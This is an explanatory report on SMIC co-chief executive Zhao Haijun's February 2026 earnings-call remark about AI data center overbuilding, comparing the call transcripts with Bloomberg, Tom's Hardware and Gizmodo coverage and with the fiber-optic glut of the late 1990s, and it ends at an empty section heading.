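# SMIC's February 2026 Warning on AI Data Center Overbuilding and the Memory Shortage

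## What were SMIC and the AI building boom like in February 2026?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others). On an earnings call on February 11, 2026, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said in passing that companies wanted to build ten years' worth of data centers in one or two years and had not fully worked out what to do with them. The press reported the remark as a warning that AI data centers might stand idle. Zhao had only a partial view of the boom, since SMIC made none of the leading AI processors in the big American data centers. SMIC was itself spending almost as much on new capacity as it took in as revenue.

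### What SMIC makes, and for whom

A foundry manufactures chips that its customers design. According to SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026), a customer designs a chip to the foundry's rules, the foundry makes a small trial batch, and the samples are packaged and tested. If they pass, SMIC works to raise the yield (the share of chips that work) and then starts mass production. It makes the chips on wafers, silicon discs 8 or 12 inches across, and the industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers a month. One 12-inch wafer counts as 2.25 of the smaller ones. At the end of 2025 SMIC could process the equivalent of 1.059 million 8-inch wafers a month, or about 470,000 12-inch wafers, according to 業績會第一現場's *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*, a machine-made transcript and translation of the February call. SMIC ranked second in the world by 2025 sales among companies that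 do only foundry work.

Most of that capacity makes mature-node chips, which use older manufacturing processes (28 nanometers and above; a smaller number denotes a newer, denser process). These chips regulate power, drive displays, sense images and control motors in products such as phones, cars and washing machines. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reported in March that SMIC planned to go deeper into these niches. Consumer electronics brought in 43% of SMIC's wafer revenue in 2025, smartphones 23%, computers and tablets 15%, industry and cars 11%, and connected devices 8%. SMIC does not list data centers separately, so its accounts do not show how much of the business depended on AI. About 85% of revenue came from China.

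SMIC also has a smaller business making more advanced chips. In 2023 it helped Huawei, the Chinese telecom and electronics group, make a 7-nanometer processor for the Mate 60 Pro phone, which the Taipei Times (2023) described as a breakthrough for two companies on US blacklists. By 2026 it was also making AI chips. In *China’s top chipmaker warns rushed AI capacity could sit idle*, Gao named Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, among the clients that wanted to raise production quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. If those are 12-inch wafers, as is usual for advanced chips, the 2025 figure was about a tenth of the company's total capacity. No single client dominated SMIC's revenue in 2025, when the largest accounted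 for 8.0% and the top five for 35.8%.

US export controls are a major reason the advanced part is small. The United States put SMIC on its Entity List in 2020, requiring suppliers to get a license to sell it American technology, and in 2024 it placed some SMIC affiliates under a stricter category of the same list. The controls limit SMIC most in lithography, the step that prints a circuit onto the wafer with light. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI processors, prints its finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet machines, whose longer wavelength prints coarser lines, so it builds up fine patterns from several exposures. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of a defect. A large chip is more likely to have a defect than a small one, and data center AI chips are very large.

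TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, which SMIC had successfully made on its newest process, N+3. TechInsights still judged N+3 unsuitable for data center AI chips because yields would be too low. Designers of those chips were competing to use an older SMIC process, N+2. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that this competition could sharply limit Cambricon's reported plan to more than triple its output in 2026. SemiAnalysis was more hopeful about Chinese supply, partly because Huawei was building its own factories. But on either view, customers wanted more working AI chips than SMIC could supply.

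### SMIC's own expansion

SMIC's revenue rose 16.2% in 2025 to a record $9.327 billion. Its capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as factories and machines, was $8.1 billion. That was 11% more than in 2024, as Lu (2026) reported in *SMIC Fourth-Quarter Profit Jumps 23%*. SMIC spent about 87 cents on new capacity for every dollar of sales, and it planned to spend roughly the same amount in 2026 as in 2025.

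SMIC spent part of that money earlier than planned, and Zhao gave analysts three reasons. A customer's product might suddenly take off, and a foundry without spare capacity could lose that customer to a rival. Political approvals could delay deliveries. Memory makers were also all ordering machines at once, so waits for equipment were getting longer. SMIC therefore ordered ahead, and took early delivery when some suppliers finished ahead of schedule. Each reason sounds sensible on its own, but SMIC was buying ahead of need even as Zhao doubted the haste of data center builders. It had bought key machines before the supporting equipment, and Zhao said some might not form complete production lines in 2026. He expected SMIC to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity that year, compared with about 50,000 in 2025, for similar spending.

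SMIC's existing factories were full. Their utilization, the share of capacity that is producing wafers, was 95.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It averaged 93.5% for the whole year, eight percentage points more than in 2024. Some capacity always goes to engineering runs, product checks and research, so Zhao treated 95% to 96% as a full load.

SMIC's gross margin still fell by 2.8 points between the third and fourth quarters, to 19.2%. Zhao attributed the fall mainly to depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. If a company pays $6 billion for machines and expects to use them for six years, it books a cost of $1 billion a year, whether the machines are busy or not. Zhao expected total depreciation to rise by about 30% in 2026 as new factories came out of their start-up phase. SMIC had charged $3.81 billion for depreciation and amortization (the equivalent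 charge for intangible assets) in 2025, so a 30% rise would add more than $1 billion a year. Zhao thought 2027 might be even harder.

SMIC's Hong Kong shares fell nearly 4% on the day, after the company forecast flat revenue for the coming quarter and a jump in depreciation, according to The Manila Times' *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand* (2026).

### The data center boom as people then measured it

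SMIC's $8.1 billion was far less than the hyperscalers, the largest cloud operators, were planning to spend. These are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Five days before Zhao spoke, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) added up the four companies' forecasts for 2026, and its $650 billion total became the standard figure. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) compared that total with $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade earlier.

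Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses an estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft. Totals from the same week differ a little, probably because Microsoft's figure is an estimate. Fortune (2026), for example, reported "more than" $630 billion. Not all of the spending is for AI. Amazon has assigned only "the majority" of its 2026 spending to its cloud arm. The four companies have since raised their combined plans for the year to between $720 billion and $740 billion, by Fitzgerald's count at the end of October. The company figures in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) add up to the top of that range.

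In January, Moody's, a credit rating firm that rates the debt that pays for data centers, projected at least $3 trillion of data center investment over five years. Capacity's *Data centre investments could reach $3tn in five years* (2026) identifies the report as the firm's global data center outlook. The sum covers servers, other computing equipment, buildings and new power supply. It is a different measure from the $650 billion because Moody's counted data center investment only. Moody's expected $500 billion of that investment in 2026 from six companies, the four above plus Oracle and CoreWeave. It said the building of new capacity was in its "early stages". But John Medina, a senior vice president there, told reporters that the capacity "will be needed at some point in the next 10 years or so", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and added that the pace of adoption was hard to predict.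 Zhao's remarks a month later were similar.

Servers lose more of their useful life than buildings do when they sit idle. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. A server that sits unused for three years has therefore lost half its accounting life, while a building that fills up late may still have decades of use left.

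The AI processors in servers need memory. DRAM is the working memory of phones, computers and servers, and holds the data they are currently using. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers thin DRAM chips, stack them and place the stack beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. SMIC makes memory, but the kinds on its product list are non-volatile, meaning they keep their contents when the power is off. A few other companies make HBM.

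Data center utilization is the share of a data center's capacity in use, but "capacity" can mean floor space, electrical power, the number of chips that customers have rented, or how hard those chips are working. A data center can be fully rented while its processors sit idle for much of the day. The 95.7% utilization rate at Zhao's foundry plants is a fairly clear measure, but no equally simple one exists for the data centers he was talking about.

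### What Zhao was in a position to know

Zhao has been co-chief executive since October 2017 and shares the post with Liang Mong Song. He was previously SMIC's chief operating officer and ran one of its Beijing subsidiaries. He has a doctorate in electronic engineering from Tsinghua University and an MBA from the University of Chicago. He told the analysts that he had lived through five memory cycles, the industry's swings between shortage and glut.

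Zhao could see orders change, and prices move with them. Over the winter, makers of cheaper phones and computers had cut their orders because they could not get enough memory, or could not get it at a price they could afford, while orders tied to AI, memory and more expensive devices rose. He also knew a good deal about equipment supply, since SMIC was waiting for machines alongside the memory makers. About a third of machines, those with top priority, arrived in four to five months, while ordinary orders took seven or eight and the slowest took twelve to sixteen. From these delivery times he could estimate when new memory factories would start producing. This first-hand evidence is fairly good, though Zhao himself warned that orders exaggerate real need during a shortage.

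None of this showed how heavily data centers in Virginia or Texas were being used. An order for a power chip shows that someone is building, but not whether the finished building will be busy. On the call, Zhao cited no usage figures for any data center, in China or abroad, and he introduced the answer containing the remark as personal observations that might not be correct. His view of overbuilding deserves about as much weight as any experienced industrialist's hunch about a neighboring industry, though he had much more evidence about memory supply.

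SMIC was benefiting from the boom that Zhao questioned. Data centers need chips made with a process called BCD, which combines power, analog and digital circuits on one piece of silicon, and SMIC could not make enough of them. It was raising prices for BCD and memory chips and moving capacity toward both. Casting doubt on data centers did not help that business, which is some evidence that Zhao was sincere. But he risked little by doing so, because the largest builders were American companies that bought their processors elsewhere.

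Zhao had more at stake with the phone and computer makers. He urged SMIC's customers not to cut their orders too far, arguing that memory for consumer devices would become easier to get, perhaps as early as the third quarter, and that companies that had run down their stocks would then lose market share. Some customers had begun to restore orders they had meant to cancel. SMIC needed those orders because its capacity was still growing, and Zhao said it would need more orders than in the previous quarter just to keep its factories as full as before.

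## What did Zhao say on February 11, and what did the headlines add?

Zhao made the data center remark while explaining why memory for AI would stay scarce for years. He compared the builders to people building railway stations before there are many passengers, but he did not predict that data centers would sit idle. Gao drew that conclusion in reporting for Bloomberg, and other outlets then added their own comparisons. Press reports also changed the meaning of Zhao's remark about a memory "crisis", which on the call was part of an argument that buyers were overreacting.

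### The last answer of the call

SMIC held the call on a Wednesday morning, shortly before the Chinese New Year. Zhao and the finance chief, Wu Junfeng, presented the results, and four brokerage analysts then asked two questions each. The last, Hu Jian of Guosen Securities, asked about SMIC's early purchases of equipment and then about memory. Zhao made the remark that reached the headlines in the last full answer of the call, although Hu's question had not mentioned data centers.

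Hu began by reminding Zhao of his rule of thumb from the previous call, in November, that when memory supply falls 5% short, prices can double. (The English transcript has "price elasticity" doubling, but Zhao presumably meant the price.) Hu said this had largely come true. Hu then asked how this memory cycle differed from earlier ones, which of them it most resembled, whether higher prices could end the shortage, and whether the squeeze would spread to foundries around the world.

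In the 業績會第一現場 transcript, Zhao offers a purely personal view and then reasons roughly like this:

1. Phones, computers and data centers usually carry more memory than they strictly need, so the question in a shortage is whether the minimum is enough.
2. Computing power is short at present, because everyone has "grand visions for artificial intelligence".
3. People want to squeeze a decade of data center construction into a year or two.
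4. They "haven't fully figured out" the uses, but "they feel they will definitely be needed in the future".
5. It is like building high-speed rail stations or highways, where "there may not be much traffic now".
6. So for some time memory makers cannot fully meet AI's demand, however heavily they invest, and the shortage "will likely persist for several years".

Zhao then spent more than half of the answer contrasting AI memory with memory for phones and computers. Phone and computer makers test and approve new memory quickly, so he expected new factories to ease their shortage first. AI customers take much longer to approve a new factory's chips. HBM also needs thinning, stacking and testing after the wafer stage, and capacity for those steps was growing slowly. Hu had asked how this cycle differed, and Zhao's answer was that AI memory and consumer memory had run short together but would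 recover at different speeds. He did not say which earlier cycle it resembled.

The data center remark is a premise in that argument. If builders bought only for workloads they could already name, their need for memory would have a limit that suppliers could plan around, but builders who buy on conviction have no such limit, at least while their money lasts. On this reading, the builders' vagueness about uses was a reason to expect a longer shortage.

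Zhao's answer seems to contradict itself. He began by saying that computing power was insufficient, and a few sentences later he compared data centers to roads without much traffic. Both can be true if he was measuring the shortage against people's plans rather than present use. A company that wants a decade's worth of machines at once will be short of machines even if it could not yet use them all. It is not clear from the transcript whether Zhao meant this, but he gave "grand visions" as the reason for the shortage, which suggests that he was thinking of future plans.

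He also neither endorsed nor disputed the builders' feeling, as described in the transcript, that the data centers will definitely be needed. He came closest to predicting idle capacity when he compared them to rail and highways, which may have little traffic at first. He did not say whether he expected the data centers to fill up later.

Elsewhere on the call, data centers came up only as a source of orders for SMIC. Nobody followed up on the remark. Hu thanked him for a clear answer, and the call ended.

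### How Bloomberg reported it

Gao's report opened by claiming that runaway spending on AI chips was "bringing forward years of future demand", meaning that companies were buying now what they would otherwise have bought later. As a result, the same sentence said, some data centers "could sit idle". Gao did not put either phrase in quotation marks. His direct quotes from Zhao cover the pace of building, the unclear uses, and the comparison with rail and highways, but not idle data centers. The Edge Singapore, which carried the report, also put the idle capacity in its headline.

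This deduction is reasonable. If companies finish ten years' worth of data centers in two years, and use grows only at the pace that "ten years' worth" implies, much of the capacity would be little used in the early years. Zhao's own comparison also suggests this, and Gao hedged with "some" and "could". But Gao wrote that SMIC was "warning" of idle data centers, so readers would take the deduction for Zhao's own forecast.

 

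The quotations also leave out a more important part of what Zhao said. Gao's version ends with the uses not having been "fully thought through", but in the transcript Zhao goes on to say that the builders are certain they will need the data centers later. Without that clause, the companies seem to be building for no particular purpose. The full sentence describes a bet on future demand, which may be rash but is a different thing to criticize.

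Gao also separated the remark from the conclusion Zhao drew from it. The article reports several paragraphs later that HBM could stay tight for years, but presents this as another effect of the spending. The rail comparison comes at the end, after a passage on Huawei and Cambricon. On the call, Zhao said all of this in a few consecutive sentences. A reader of the article could easily conclude that he expected too many data centers and too little memory, without seeing that he had inferred the shortage from the construction.

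The two forecasts are also in tension. The shortage Zhao forecast would last for years only if companies kept building data centers. If many data centers stood idle, their owners would probably stop ordering processors, and demand for HBM would fall too. Companies could keep building for a while despite the idle capacity if investors were patient, but someone who expected data centers to stand idle soon would have had little reason to expect memory to stay scarce for several years.

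Other accounts from the same day suggest that the emphasis of the coverage depended heavily on editors' choices. Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans)* (2026), a condensed transcript for investors, has a headline about smartphones and the easing of the memory shortage, and its list of main points omits Zhao's remark about ten years of data centers. The highlights at the top of the 業績會第一現場 transcript also omit it. The risks they list are to SMIC itself, from mismatched equipment deliveries and rising depreciation. Lu, writing for Yicai Global, led with SMIC's profit.

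### What other outlets added

Tom's Hardware's *China's top chipmaker warns that rushed AI data center capacity could remain idle* took its quotations from Bloomberg and added a comparison. According to its first sentence, Zhao warned that AI data centers could end up like those "built in China's suburbs" a few years earlier, where many operators were still looking for tenants. Zhao doesn't mention those Chinese data centers in either transcript or in Bloomberg's quotations.

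Zhao drew an analogy with transport and did not point to China's own empty data centers. A journalist could fairly make that comparison, since China did have many underused data centers, and Tom's Hardware goes on to describe them in its own voice. But coming from the head of China's largest foundry, it would have been something like evidence from someone in a position to know.

The Tom's Hardware headline also changed what Zhao was doubting. He had said that people had not worked out what the data centers were for. In the headline, they had not thought through "utilizing" the capacity, which is closer to a claim about how busy the machines would be. The article itself is more balanced, noting that developers such as OpenAI and xAI would argue that they can use virtually all the computing resources they get. This partly restores the confidence missing from Bloomberg's quotation.

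Gizmodo's *Top Chinese Chipmaker Warns Rapid Data Center Buildout Plan Is Half-Baked* went further. Under the headline, it summarized Zhao as saying that companies wanted ten years of data centers "in a year with no clear plan". Zhao had said one or two years, and he had questioned what the data centers would be used for. Gizmodo also presented the remark as a stark warning to big tech, although Zhao had named no company or country and Chinese firms were also building many data centers.

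Gizmodo then added its own comparison, to the fiber-optic cables that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s, most of which lay unused for years. The comparison was more careful than the headline suggests, because Gizmodo pointed out that much of the fiber eventually came into use and that AI chips may not last long enough to be put to use later.

Tom's Hardware and Gizmodo both relied on Bloomberg for Zhao's words, so their articles are not additional evidence of what he said. That evidence comes from Gao's report and the two transcripts.

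### The "crisis" in memory

Zhao made the crisis remark in reply to the first analyst to speak, Huang Leping of Huatai Securities, who had asked when demand for cheaper phones would reach its low point. Zhao said that shortages make demand look larger than it is. He gave the example of a traveler who cannot get a seat on Air China and tries China Eastern, then China Southern, so that one passenger looks like several.

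In the 業績會第一現場 transcript, Zhao then says "a sense of crisis" has amplified the demand for memory and everyone is "somewhat panicked and anxious". He blames this amplified demand for pushing up prices and for the stocks middlemen were holding. He then pleads with customers not to cut their orders too far. The crisis here is largely a state of mind among buyers, and Zhao brings it up to persuade his customers to stay calm.

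The better-known phrase, "crisis mode", does not occur in either transcript. Zuhair's *Even China's Largest Chip Company, SMIC, Isn't Safe From DRAM Shortages* quotes Zhao as saying that the industry is in "urgent crisis mode to race to secure memory", and credits the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia. The quotations around the phrase match the transcripts, where Zhao says that memory and power chips are in short supply, that middlemen are stockpiling in the hope of higher prices, and that they may release their stocks when new capacity arrives. Nikkei Asia may have translated the "sense of crisis" passage more freely.

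Thairath Online's *Memory Chip Market Enters Crisis Mode Amid Severe Shortage* (2026), which lists Nikkei and CNBC as its sources, supports that guess. It reports the phrase alongside the airline comparison and Zhao's five earlier memory cycles, both from his answer to Huang. It also includes his point about inflated orders and mentions the double-booking and hoarding in its headline. But it calls the shortage "unprecedented", a word in neither transcript, while Zhao said he had seen the same panic in previous cycles.

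The shortage was still real. Later on the call, Zhao told another analyst, Kuai Jian of Oriental Securities, that many companies could not get enough memory, and he expected AI memory to stay scarce for years. But even in Zuhair's version, "crisis mode" describes how companies were behaving as they raced for supplies, while Thairath Online's headline used it to describe the market itself.

| Subject | Zhao in the fuller transcript | Press report | Later headline or opening |
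|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the data centers | Uses not fully worked out, but builders feel sure of future need | Gao: uses not "fully thought through" | Gizmodo: "half-baked" |
| Comparison | Rail stations and highways | Gao: rail stations and highways | Tom's Hardware: China's empty data centers |
| Idle data centers | No prediction | Gao, in paraphrase: some "could sit idle" | Tom's Hardware: capacity "could remain idle" |
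| Rush for memory | A "sense of crisis" inflates demand | Zuhair: "urgent crisis mode" | Thairath Online: market "enters crisis mode" |

### How far to trust the wording

Zhao almost certainly gave both answers in Chinese, since SMIC's rule for the call was to answer questions in Chinese if they were asked in Chinese. Neither transcript includes the Chinese text. Every English version is therefore a translation, and small differences between them, such as "people" in one and "companies" in another, matter little.

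According to a note at the end of the fuller transcript, an AI language model generated it, partly from automatic subtitles. It contains obvious mistakes. Guo Guangli, the board secretary, hands over to herself for the closing remarks, and one of Zhao's replies runs into the analyst's thanks before part of it is repeated. The transcript is good enough for following an argument, but individual phrases could be wrong.

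Parts of the data center remark are still well supported. All three accounts include the point about compressing ten years of building into one or two. Gao and the fuller transcript both include Zhao's doubt about how the data centers will be used and his comparison with rail and highways. It is also fairly certain that Zhao did not predict idle data centers, since no such prediction appears in either transcript or in anything Gao quoted. Dolphin Research's transcript is weaker evidence on this point because it is condensed and also omits the doubt about uses.

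The clause about the builders' certainty has the weakest support, since its only source is the machine-made transcript. It is probably genuine, though, because it fits the context. People who build a railway ahead of the traffic normally expect the traffic to come, and Zhao's conclusion about a long shortage makes more sense if the builders are confident.

The accounts also differ on what would remain scarce. In Gao's report and the fuller transcript, it is mainly memory for AI, above all HBM. In Dolphin Research's version, "the compute gap will persist for years". That would mean a lasting shortage of computing power, which would contradict the headlines about idle data centers much more directly. Zhao later said something similar. On November 13, Zhang (2026) reported in *中芯国际赵海军：AI算力供不应求，2027年半导体代工产能将非常紧缺* that Zhao had said demand for AI computing exceeded supply. This is consistent with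 Dolphin Research's wording, although nine months of strong orders could also have changed his mind.

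## When does building years ahead leave data centers idle?

Whether a data center built years early stands idle depends mostly on how fast demand grows compared with what its builders expected. Leaving AI chips idle costs more than leaving a building or a grid connection idle, because the chips lose much of their value in a few years while the others can still be used after a decade. The telecom companies that laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s relied on wildly exaggerated growth figures. Many went bankrupt, even though spare fiber was cheaper to leave unused than AI chips are.

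### What early buying does to sellers and owners

The early buying that Gao described, or pulled-forward demand, causes different problems for the companies that sell equipment and the companies that own it.

Suppose data center builders would have bought 100 units of equipment over a decade, at 10 a year. Instead they buy 50 a year for two years and then stop. The supplier still has all its customers, but if it expanded its factory to make 50 units a year, it has nothing to make in year three. If the equipment lasts five years and owners replace whatever wears out, orders return only in years six and seven. During the first two years, the supplier can't tell from its order book whether customers will keep buying 50 units a year or are buying a decade's worth early.

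The owner, by contrast, has too much equipment and too little work for it. Suppose demand for computing grows at a steady annual rate *g*, and by year two the owner has built all the capacity it will need in year ten. Eight years of growth remain, so the share of capacity in use in year two is (1+*g*)^-8. The table gives illustrative results.

| Yearly growth in demand | Share used in year two | Share used in year five | Average, years two to six |
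|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 62% | 57% |
| 20% | 23% | 40% | 35% |
| 30% | 12% | 27% | 22% |

The faster a business grows, the more its needs in year ten exceed its needs in year two, so building for year ten in year two leaves more capacity idle. The last column covers years two to six, which is the full life of equipment that is installed in year two and lasts five years. At 30% growth, servers installed in year two would do 22% of the work they were capable of and then need replacing four years before demand reached the level they were bought to meet.

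### Ten years' worth at what growth rate?

The table assumes that demand grows as planned. Ten years of planned 30% growth is a 13.8-fold rise. If demand actually grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches that level in under three years. An owner that opened all the capacity planned for those ten years in year two would immediately have 45% of it in use, instead of the 12% expected with 30% growth, and would run short before the end of year three.

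A company can also build too much because it overestimates growth. If it expects demand to grow 2.5-fold a year and builds three years ahead, it will expand its capacity almost 16-fold. If demand then grows by only 30% a year, the company will need more than ten years to fill what it has built.

The same data centers can therefore be three years' worth of capacity or ten, depending on how fast demand grows. Zhao's "ten years" assumes a growth rate, which he did not give on the call. If he was assuming the growth rate of ordinary cloud computing and the builders were assuming that of AI, they could agree on how much was being built and still disagree about whether it would be idle.

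### Railways last longer than chips

Zhao's comparison with railways and highways works well for data center buildings but less well for the hardware inside them. In an analysis quoted by Fortune (2026) in April, rail tracks and steel mills had accounting lives of 40 to 45 years, while hyperscalers were spreading the cost of AI hardware over roughly five or six. Eight idle years at the start would use up at most a fifth of a railway's life, but probably all of a server's useful life.

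A railway's long life does not protect the people who pay for it, though, because interest on the loans is due even while the track is unused. American railroads went through two cycles of boom and bust after the Civil War, which ended in the depressions of 1873 and 1893, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, published during the fiber slump.

AI chips can outlast their accounting lives. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud business shut down its last P100 chips nine years after the model's launch, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. At one research cluster, operators physically replaced fewer than 1% of the chips a year. This is good evidence against the idea that the chips burn out in three years. But Zeoli counts the retirement ages from each model's launch, and cloud companies may have installed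 some chips a year or two later, in which case those chips ran for less time.

The bigger problem with buying chips early is that newer ones outclass them. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, because the same amount of useful work keeps getting cheaper to buy. If the computing a dollar buys rises by 30% a year, a dollar spent on chips in year ten buys about eight times as much as one spent in year two. Zeoli thinks the hardware lasts longer than either side of the debate assumes, but also finds that a chip earns most of its money early in its life. An owner who installs a chip before there is work for it loses some of those early years.

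The outcome in the earlier example of 100 units is worse if the units are servers that last five years. If the owner needs 10 servers in year one, 10 more each year until year five, and 50 from then on, buying 10 a year meets that need exactly, because new servers replace the old ones. Buying 50 a year for two years instead provides 500 server-years of capacity, but the owner needs only 200 of them before the last servers wear out at the end of year six. In year seven it needs 50 servers and has none, so it has to start buying again with four years left in the decade that the original 100 were meant to cover.

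Companies disagree about how long servers last. According to Hudson Labs, Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, while Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years. But even the longest of these estimates is far shorter than the life of a railway.

A builder can therefore sensibly secure land, permits and a grid connection early, and perhaps put up the outer building. It can add cooling and electrical equipment one hall at a time, and should buy the chips last. Even the building involves some risk. Rajgopal notes that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. A hall designed for 2026 servers may not suit those of 2032. Land and a power supply are safer because they depend less on which generation of chips is used.

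Tenants have started to adjust their leases for this reason. American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI tenants now want shorter terms that match the life of their computing equipment, with options to renew, according to the Moody's report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Fortune (2026), reporting on the same analysis, put that life at four to six years. A tenant can leave when its servers are out of date, leaving the landlord with a building that could last decades more. Tenants often have to offer a financial backstop to make such deals attractive to landlords.

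SMIC's own early equipment purchases, which Zhao defended on the same call, were more like the railway than the AI chip, because old chipmaking machines can remain useful. SMIC's factories for 8-inch wafers, the older format, were running above their rated capacity at the end of 2025. In the 業績會第一現場 transcript, Zhao even sees an advantage in machines that SMIC has not yet used, because the company can better plan when their depreciation starts. Leaving AI chips unused would also delay the accounting charge, but they would keep losing value as newer chips came out.

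### The fiber boom of the late 1990s

An optical fiber is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. It is "dark" until a carrier "lights" it by installing lasers and other electronics. Fordahl (2002) reported for the Associated Press that dozens of companies spent about $90 billion in five years to lay nearly 40 million miles of fiber in the United States. Totals like this count each strand separately, so a cable with 100 strands adds 100 miles of fiber for every mile of trench.

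The companies built so much partly because they believed analysts' false claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) traces the claim to a 1997 press release from the carrier WorldCom and a 1998 US government report. Traffic may have grown that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, but after that it roughly doubled each year, as Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, showed at the time. In *Internet growth*, he called even this slower rate unprecedented.

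Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. A carrier that built for three years of such growth would have needed about 4,100 times its starting capacity. Traffic that doubles yearly takes twelve years to grow that much. No carrier expanded on that scale, but overestimating growth can turn a plan for the near future into more than a decade's supply.

How much of the fiber was idle depends on what one counts. Deseret News reported in 2001 that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active, and a figure of 3% also became popular. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, traced the 3% to a study by the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which estimated average traffic as a share of the capacity that carriers had already switched on. The same study estimated that carriers had switched on 35% of their fiber. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that 10% of fibers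 carried traffic and that carriers had switched on only 10% of the channels on those fibers, or about 1% of the total capacity possible with all the electronics installed.

A low percentage did not always mean waste. Networks need room for their busiest moments, and average use had historically been only about 15%, so Merrill Lynch treated 15% as a rough sign that carriers would soon need more capacity. Carriers had also installed much of the spare fiber on purpose. According to Laser Focus World, the glass was a small fraction of a system's cost, and carriers spent far more on rights of way and digging. Once a trench was open, it made sense to lay a cable with up to 432 strands and leave spare ducts beside it. The lasers and electronics were expensive, but carriers could add them in stages, sometimes one channel at a time.

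*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* disputes that American carriers built too much physical network. It separates the routes that carriers owned from those they shared through swaps and leases, and finds excess only in the sharing. But it measures route miles, so it does not show how much of the capacity along each route carried traffic.

A TeleGeography analyst said in TechNewsWorld's *Bandwidth Glut a Thing of the Past* that bandwidth prices fell by 50% to 60% a year, which led to many bankruptcies. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, failed in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. An accounting fraud of about $11 billion brought down WorldCom later that year.

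Equipment makers fared much like the supplier in the earlier example. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, laid off about a fifth of its staff in April 2001 as sales slumped, and its market value eventually fell from a peak of $181 billion to a few billion, according to Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*. Shares in Nortel, which made network systems, lost about 93% of their value in the year to September 2001.

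Global Crossing's failure shows a limit of the arithmetic above, because the company had forecast demand roughly correctly. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, recalls that its business plan assumed traffic would double each year, and it did. But the company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. The rivals got them, and many built for the mythical growth rate. A data center owner could likewise forecast the market correctly and still have empty halls because its competitors had built for the same customers.

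### How long the fiber waited

Traffic kept growing, and one analyst estimated that it rose by 85% in the United States in 2002. Forecasts of when it would fill the networks depended heavily on the assumed growth rate. Merrill Lynch estimated in April 2002 that average use would reach 15% that year if traffic grew by 70% annually, but not until late 2003 or early 2004 if it grew by 50%. The Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade group, predicted a shortage by 2003 at the latest. Its president, Matthew Flanigan, conceded in about 2006 that there had been "a lot of dark fiber for a lot of years".

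By then the market had started to recover, and carriers had sold most of the spare circuits on many undersea cables. Demand for international capacity grew more than 22-fold in the seven years after 2002, according to TeleGeography figures in Cablefax, and operators met it by upgrading their existing networks and activating more channels on them.

Much of the fiber laid around 2000 may never have carried any traffic. The blog post *No Information Super Traffic Jam?* (2007) quotes Odlyzko as saying that year that all US internet traffic would fit on one or two strands, while most routes had hundreds. By 2023 his impression was that carriers had never lit much of that fiber because better fiber had come on the market, though they did pull new fiber through some of the empty ducts. He asked for solid data on this, so it is only an expert's impression. If he is right, traffic caught up with the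 working equipment in about five years, and the simplest parts, such as the ducts, stayed useful longest.

The buyers who gained from the recovery were often not the companies that had paid to lay the fiber. Some had bought dark fiber cheaply after the crash, as Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006) observed. A glut can leave society with useful infrastructure even if the people who financed it lose everything they invested.

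AI chips have a shorter useful life than fiber. Engineers designed fiber to last 25 or 30 years, although carriers might replace it after 10 or 15, so fiber that sat unused for five years still had most of its life left. An AI chip that sits unused for five years is near the end of its accounting life. Idle chips also waste more of the original investment. Extra strands added little to the cost of digging a trench, whereas most of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment. A carrier with 90% of a cable's strands dark has therefore wasted fairly little money, while a data center owner with 90% of its servers idle has wasted most of what it spent.

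AI chips are more like the lasers and electronics, which carriers could buy as they needed them. Carriers still overspent on this equipment. Hecht quotes a market analyst who called 1999 to 2001 "the drunken sailor years", when network operators bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment they did not need.

The two industries also differ in ways that make AI look safer. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) emphasizes the technological and regulatory changes that set off the telecom boom. Hundreds of companies entered the market, and because carriers kept their traffic secret, nobody knew how much there was in total. A few very large companies dominate AI data centers, and they publish their spending plans, so each has a better idea of what the others are building, although they publish much less about how busy their machines are.

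### The case for building early

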